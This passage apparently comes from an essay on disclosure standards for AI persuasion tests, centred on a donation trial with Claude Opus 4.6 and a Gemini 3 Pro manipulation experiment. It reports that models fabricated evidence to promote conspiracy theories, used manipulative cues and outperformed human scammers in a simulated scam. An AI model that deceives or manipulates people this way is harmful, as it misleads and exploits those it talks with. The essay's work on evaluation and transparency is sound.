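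Under STREAM, a developer should state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active and how it elicited the model's abilities. It should also show an example test item, compare the model with a suitable baseline and explain how the results support its conclusion about risk. The item on safeguards applies directly to persuasion evaluations, because readers need to know whether the score came from a helpful-only model.

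STREAM's elicitation item needs more adaptation for persuasion tests. In a biology test, better elicitation usually produces more correct answers, and few people would forbid those. A persuasion test has no answer key, and the testers may rule out the most effective methods. A developer could describe its software, computing time and number of attempts in full, as STREAM expects, without mentioning that the model had to tell the truth. Anyone extending the standard to manipulation would have to add an item on permitted and barred tactics.

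### The standards compared

In the table, "in effect" means that no item explicitly requires the information, but authors could hardly meet the standard without reporting it.

| Standard | Binding or voluntary | Requires the prompt | Requires tactic limits | Requires a statement of what the score cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Voluntary; does not track persuasion | No | No | No, though OpenAI treats one-time elicitation as a lower bound |
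| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Voluntary; covers manipulation | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Voluntary; no persuasion threshold | No | No | Partly, through its account of remaining risk |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Voluntary way to meet a binding law | Probably to the regulator, through samples; not to the public | In effect to the regulator; not to the public | Partly to the regulator, through safety margins and uncertainties |
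| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2026) | Binding | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Binding | No | No | No |
| CONSORT 2025 | Voluntary, but many medical journals require it | In effect | Only limits needed for replication | Partly, under general limitations |
| TIDieR (2014) | Voluntary, but some medical journals require it | In effect | Only limits that form part of the intervention | No |
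| Preregistration | Usually voluntary | Depends on the form | No | No |
| STREAM (2025) | Voluntary proposal for chemistry and biology | Partly, through the account of elicitation | Active safeguards only | Partly, through the link from results to conclusion |

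## What a disclosure of tactic limits should say

A new rule requiring testers to list the tactics they barred is worthwhile only if omitting this information misleads people or easily could. The donation trial is a good case to check because it drew attention well outside universities, and a hurried reader would miss the restriction on its AI.

### How the donation result travelled

Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to use a single strategy, facts about what a donation achieves, but they don't mention this restriction in the abstract. They put the AI's effect at nearly three times the canvassers' in the June abstract and at more than three times in the revised one.

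The press summaries leave out the strategy. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) covers the donation trial in one sentence, which mentions "substantially more real-money donations to charity" but not the AI's instructions. Clark (2026) calls the results "definitive" in *Import AI 462*, and his opening summary doesn't mention the strategy either. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude.

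Both writers do mention a different restriction, a cap that held the AI to human speed and message length. Techdirt quotes the finding that coached debaters could tie with the AI under this cap, and Clark notes that people can match the AI under "some artificial constraints". They probably mention the cap because it was in the abstract. Someone who read only these summaries could reasonably think that the AI was unrestricted whenever the cap was off.

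The Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad turned the ratio into the headline *أكثر إقناعًا من البشر بثلاثة أضعاف* (2026), or "three times more persuasive than humans". This stretches the result in another way, because the ratio compares the extra money raised by one model and by 18 fundraisers. The AI's effect on opinions was a little under twice the canvassers'. The AI also didn't persuade three times as many people to give. In the June version of the paper, the share of participants who donated anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and much of Claude's lead came from larger gifts.

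The main policy documents don't help to trace the figure further. The European code, version 3 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework all came out before the paper and couldn't have cited it, so later versions will be a better test.

None of these three pieces presents the donation figure as the most an AI could raise. Techdirt expects AI systems to become even more persuasive, and Clark limits his claim to what they can do "today". On this evidence, reading the figure as a ceiling is a risk, not an observed error. But three pieces are a small sample, and all are mainly about whether AI beats people. An official deciding whether a model is safe to release would be looking for a limit, and so would be more likely to read the figure as one.

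Techdirt also quotes a reaction closer to the misreading. Tom Stafford, a professor of psychology at the University of Sheffield, thinks the findings are good news for human reasonableness because the AI persuaded people by giving them facts. He expects the "constraint that persuasion requires evidence" to tie what people can be persuaded of to what can reasonably be claimed about reality. But the models in the opinion studies relied on facts at least partly because the researchers prompted them to, so some of the constraint he describes came from the prompt.

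The link between checkable claims and opinion change gives Stafford's reading some support. But when GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them, so even if people want evidence, false evidence can persuade them.

### Six things to disclose

The disclosure statement proposed here is a synthesis made for this reference, not an existing standard. Each of its six fields records information whose absence made some earlier result hard to interpret.

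- Tactics barred, permitted and prescribed. Testers should always cover false claims here, even if only to report that the prompt didn't mention them.
- The reason for each limit. An ethics exclusion may remove something a fraudster would use, whereas researchers who pick a strategy for its past success are trying to raise the score.
- The model version and its refusals. Testers should count refusals separately for each position the model had to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, and an average over all positions would hide this.
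- Whether the model complied, and how the testers checked. Llama-3.1-405B barely increased its false claims when invited to fabricate, and only a fact-check revealed this.
- Tactics observed in the transcripts. A model may ignore the tactics it was offered or use ones that nobody mentioned.
- The claim the score supports, including the people and the outcome it applies to.

The table fills in the statement for the donation trial and for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro experiment. For Gemini, "not stated" means that the manipulation section of the safety report does not give the information.

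| Field | Donation trial | Gemini 3 Pro experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics barred | Every method except the prescribed one. Rule on false claims: not stated in the main text | Not stated |
| Tactics permitted | Concrete facts about what a donation achieves | Manipulative mechanisms that the model could use or ignore. False claims: not stated |
| Tactics prescribed | "Impact-efficacy" information | No single method; the model had to argue for an assigned position |
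| Reason for each limit | The strategy had worked in an earlier study. Reason for allowing only one: not stated in the main text | An ethics committee approved the study. Any limits it set: not stated |
| Model version and refusals | Claude Opus 4.6. Refusals: not stated in the main text | Final version of Gemini 3 Pro, after tests of several versions. Refusals: not stated |
| Compliance, and how testers checked | Participants rated the AI on seven mechanisms. Any direct check: not stated in the main text | An automated count of manipulative cues. Rates: not stated |
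| Tactics observed in transcripts | Not stated in the main text | More manipulative cues than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Which ones: not stated |
| Claim the score supports | With this strategy, Claude can raise giving from a £1 bonus by at least 16.6 points among similar people | With these instructions, the model beat flashcards on most measures and did not come near the alert threshold |

Some of the gaps in the donation column would be easy to fill. Hackenburg and colleagues publish the exact prompts in an appendix, so they could settle the question about false claims with one sentence in the main text. Reporting the observed tactics would take more work, because someone would have to code the conversations. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow the team to share most transcripts, but the public data include measures computed from them, and a count of the tactics Claude used would be another.

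The claim in the last row is about Claude's own effect, not the "more than three times" ratio that made the headlines. The canvassers also worked under restrictions. They had to persuade people by text, couldn't paste in prepared answers, and couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that some of these restrictions may have slowed the canvassers. The ratio might have been higher if Claude had been allowed more tactics, and lower if the canvassers had been given more freedom. It is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound, and a disclosure should list the limits on both sides whenever the headline result is a comparison.

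The refusal rate missing from the Gemini column is hard to estimate from other evidence. Google DeepMind reports that outside testers ran about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy and found few overtly harmful responses, which suggests the model is cautious. But Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro would argue for almost anything they asked, which suggests it is compliant. Neither result shows how often the model refused in the experiment on people.

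### The sentence that goes with the number

Most people who repeat a score will not repeat a table, so each headline number also needs a qualification that fits in one sentence. For the donation trial, it could be:

> Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use only facts about what a donation achieves. It raised giving from a £1 bonus by 21.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0). The trial did not test whether other tactics would increase giving more.

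For Gemini 3 Pro, it could be:

Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert threshold when manipulative tactics were available but optional. Its highest odds ratio for belief change, compared with flashcards, was 3.6. But the safety report's manipulation section does not state whether the model could make false claims.

The 3.6 figure comes from the later card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind calls it a "maximum" there, which readers could easily take to mean the most the model can do.

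The safety report also mentions a safety margin. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model may have reached a critical level, it allows for uncertainty, including the limits of its evaluations. If untested tactics are one of those limits, Google DeepMind could add that to the report in a few words and give readers a reason to trust the margin.

### What stronger tests would add

A disclosure can state that the score may be lower than the model's best performance, but not by how much. Measuring that gap requires a paired test, in which researchers randomly assign participants to a restricted or a permissive arm and keep the model, the position and the rest of the prompt the same.

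Hackenburg and colleagues ran a paired arm for the cap on speed and length, which showed that the cap lowered the AI's result by 4.2 points. They didn't run one for the donation strategy. The contrast in press coverage suggests that running a paired arm also makes a restriction more widely known, since journalists report findings more readily than methods.

The conspiracy experiments suggest how many participants a paired test would need. In the permissive and truthful-only studies of standard GPT-4o, roughly 400 people per study heard the model promote a theory. The published confidence intervals imply that a paired test of that size would detect a true gap of about 3.7 points 80% of the time. Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many people, so a gap of 1.9 points would take about 1,600 per arm.

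Adding a second arm isn't very expensive when the persuader is an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, so 1,600 sessions of 20 minutes would cost about £6,400 before platform fees. A second AI arm would have needed no extra canvassers, who earned £140 an hour. Their 1,020 donation conversations, at about ten minutes each, would have cost roughly £24,000 in talking time alone. The harder problem is ethical, because people in the permissive arm may hear lies.

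Testing several prompts and reporting the best result reduces the risk that one badly chosen strategy makes a capable model look weak, and it doesn't require any dishonest prompts. But the best result is usually partly luck. In the petition experiment, if all eight strategies had been equally good, sampling error alone would have put the top one about 2 points above the average. To correct for this, researchers need new participants or cross-fitting, as in the *Levers* experiments, and either option makes the study larger. Even then, if every prompt required honesty, the best result is weak evidence of how persuasive the model would be if it lied.

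Scores should have separate labels for truthful-only tests, permissive tests, and tests whose honesty rule is absent or unstated. The donation trial would need the third label, judging by its main text. Labels would take almost no effort to add and are short enough to keep in a headline or chart. Each should come with the measured share of false claims, because a label describes the model's instructions and not its behaviour. The Llama arm with the deception prompt, for example, would count as permissive even though the model lied only slightly more than usual.

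Every persuasion evaluation could include a label and the short statement. Paired arms and a search for better prompts are worth doing mainly when a developer uses a low score to argue that a model is safe, because that argument depends on how much more persuasive the model could have been.

### Prompts that could help manipulators

The most obvious objection to full disclosure is that a manipulator could copy a published prompt. The donation researchers, Hackenburg and colleagues, take a middle position by publishing their prompts word for word but withholding most transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute bases its policy on concerns that transcripts often contain personal data and that someone could use transcripts labelled with persuasion outcomes to train more persuasive models.

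The concern about training is reasonable, but publishing prompts also carries some risk, because a good prompt can increase persuasion about as much as training does. In the *Levers* experiments, training a model to pick the most persuasive reply raised the effect of the researchers' own open models by 2.3 points, and the information prompt beat the plain instruction to be persuasive by the same amount.

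The size of the risk depends on the prompt. A campaign manager could think of "use facts and evidence" without reading a paper, and El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) note that companies already sell tools for writing persuasive text. A tested script for deceiving lonely people would be more useful to a criminal, so researchers have good reason to keep it private.

They can do so and still disclose the restriction. If they wrote "False claims permitted, invented identities barred, appeals to guilt permitted", readers would learn what the score covers without learning how to use any of these tactics well. The category names are already public, since Google DeepMind built its list of manipulative mechanisms on the published paper by El-Sayed and colleagues.

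Category names can be vague. "Emotional appeals" could mean a sad story or a threat, and a developer might prefer the milder name. Vetted reviewers could read the full prompts in confidence and publish a short note on whether the categories describe them accurately. Google DeepMind already uses outside testers, and under the European code the AI Office already receives a report that the public doesn't see, so confidential review would not be a large step. It would work only if the reviewers were independent enough to object, so readers should know who they were and who paid them.

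### Harm to participants

A permissive trial exposes people to the tactics that make researchers worry about AI persuasion. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes one such trial, a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which the scammer builds up trust before exploiting it. Participants trusted the chatbot more than they trusted human scammers and were more likely to comply with its request. Even if a simulation spares people a financial loss, it can't entirely spare them the experience of trusting someone who is using them.

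Debriefing can repair some of the damage, as the corrective conversations in the first conspiracy experiment did. The harm from a permissive version of the donation trial would be harder to undo. If Claude invented figures about Save the Children, people would donate real money because of a lie, and the charity's reputation could suffer. Researchers could instead use a fictitious charity, as Google DeepMind did in its larger study, and give every participant the full bonus after the debriefing.

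Some tactics, including threats and the exploitation of someone's grief, should stay out of human trials even with these protections. Researchers who bar a tactic to protect participants can still name the category, give the reason, and report that its effect is unknown, so that readers know the score omits it.

### Disclosures that nobody reads

The donation result supports the objection that people often ignore long disclosures. The researchers stated the restriction in the main text, but the summaries by Techdirt and Clark omitted it. Requiring another page of methods probably wouldn't have changed that.

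A disclosure's placement may matter more than its length. Techdirt's article quotes the abstract three times and then several passages from the discussion section. In the June version, neither part mentions that the study used a single strategy. The suggestions for future research include spoken conversation and higher stakes, but not other strategies. A sentence about the restriction in the abstract or beside the limitations would have been where a journalist was already looking.

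Regulators, other researchers and anyone comparing two models need the full statement, and they are more likely to read it in a table than to search an appendix for it. The one-sentence version has to be enough for everyone else. Developers could print that sentence in the same cell or caption as the score, so that anyone who copies the score alone has to remove the sentence deliberately.

### Lower bounds and alarm

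Calling every score a lower bound could also lead people to think that AI persuasion has no limit. If no test can lower the estimate of AI's persuasiveness, no result can reassure anyone, and readers may reasonably question the purpose of testing.

A lower bound leaves open whether the true maximum is much higher, so researchers can also report what they know about the size of the gap. For the donation trial, the petition results suggest that other methods of the same kind would add only a modest gain, but there is no such evidence about how much invented figures would add. A careful summary would mention both facts instead of using "lower bound" on its own.

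An effect in one conversation is also different from an effect on society. Stafford, as quoted by Techdirt, points out that people are naturally sceptical and can choose whether to open themselves to persuasion, while the studies asked participants for about 14 minutes of conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues agree with much of this, noting that platforms can block an AI's access to the people it is supposed to persuade, and that for mass persuasion the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. So the figure of "at least 16.6 points" applies to people who have agreed to talk. A fundraising campaign, real or fraudulent, would first have to get people into the conversation, and many would ignore it.

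Hackenburg and colleagues are more worried than Stafford about who benefits. Governments, companies and campaigns that can afford the best systems could gain influence over everyone else, although cheap persuasive AI might also help small charities and people who represent themselves in court. None of these arguments depends on an estimate of how persuasive AI could be at most, because the advantage the researchers measured is large enough to take seriously even if no other tactic would improve on it.

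A developer that wants to claim an upper limit needs more evidence than a low score. It could test a version of the model without refusals, let a separate team search for stronger prompts, and publish how much each round of searching raised the score. If the last several rounds barely raised it, readers would have some reason to believe the model was close to its limit on that task, at least for the tactics the team was allowed to try.
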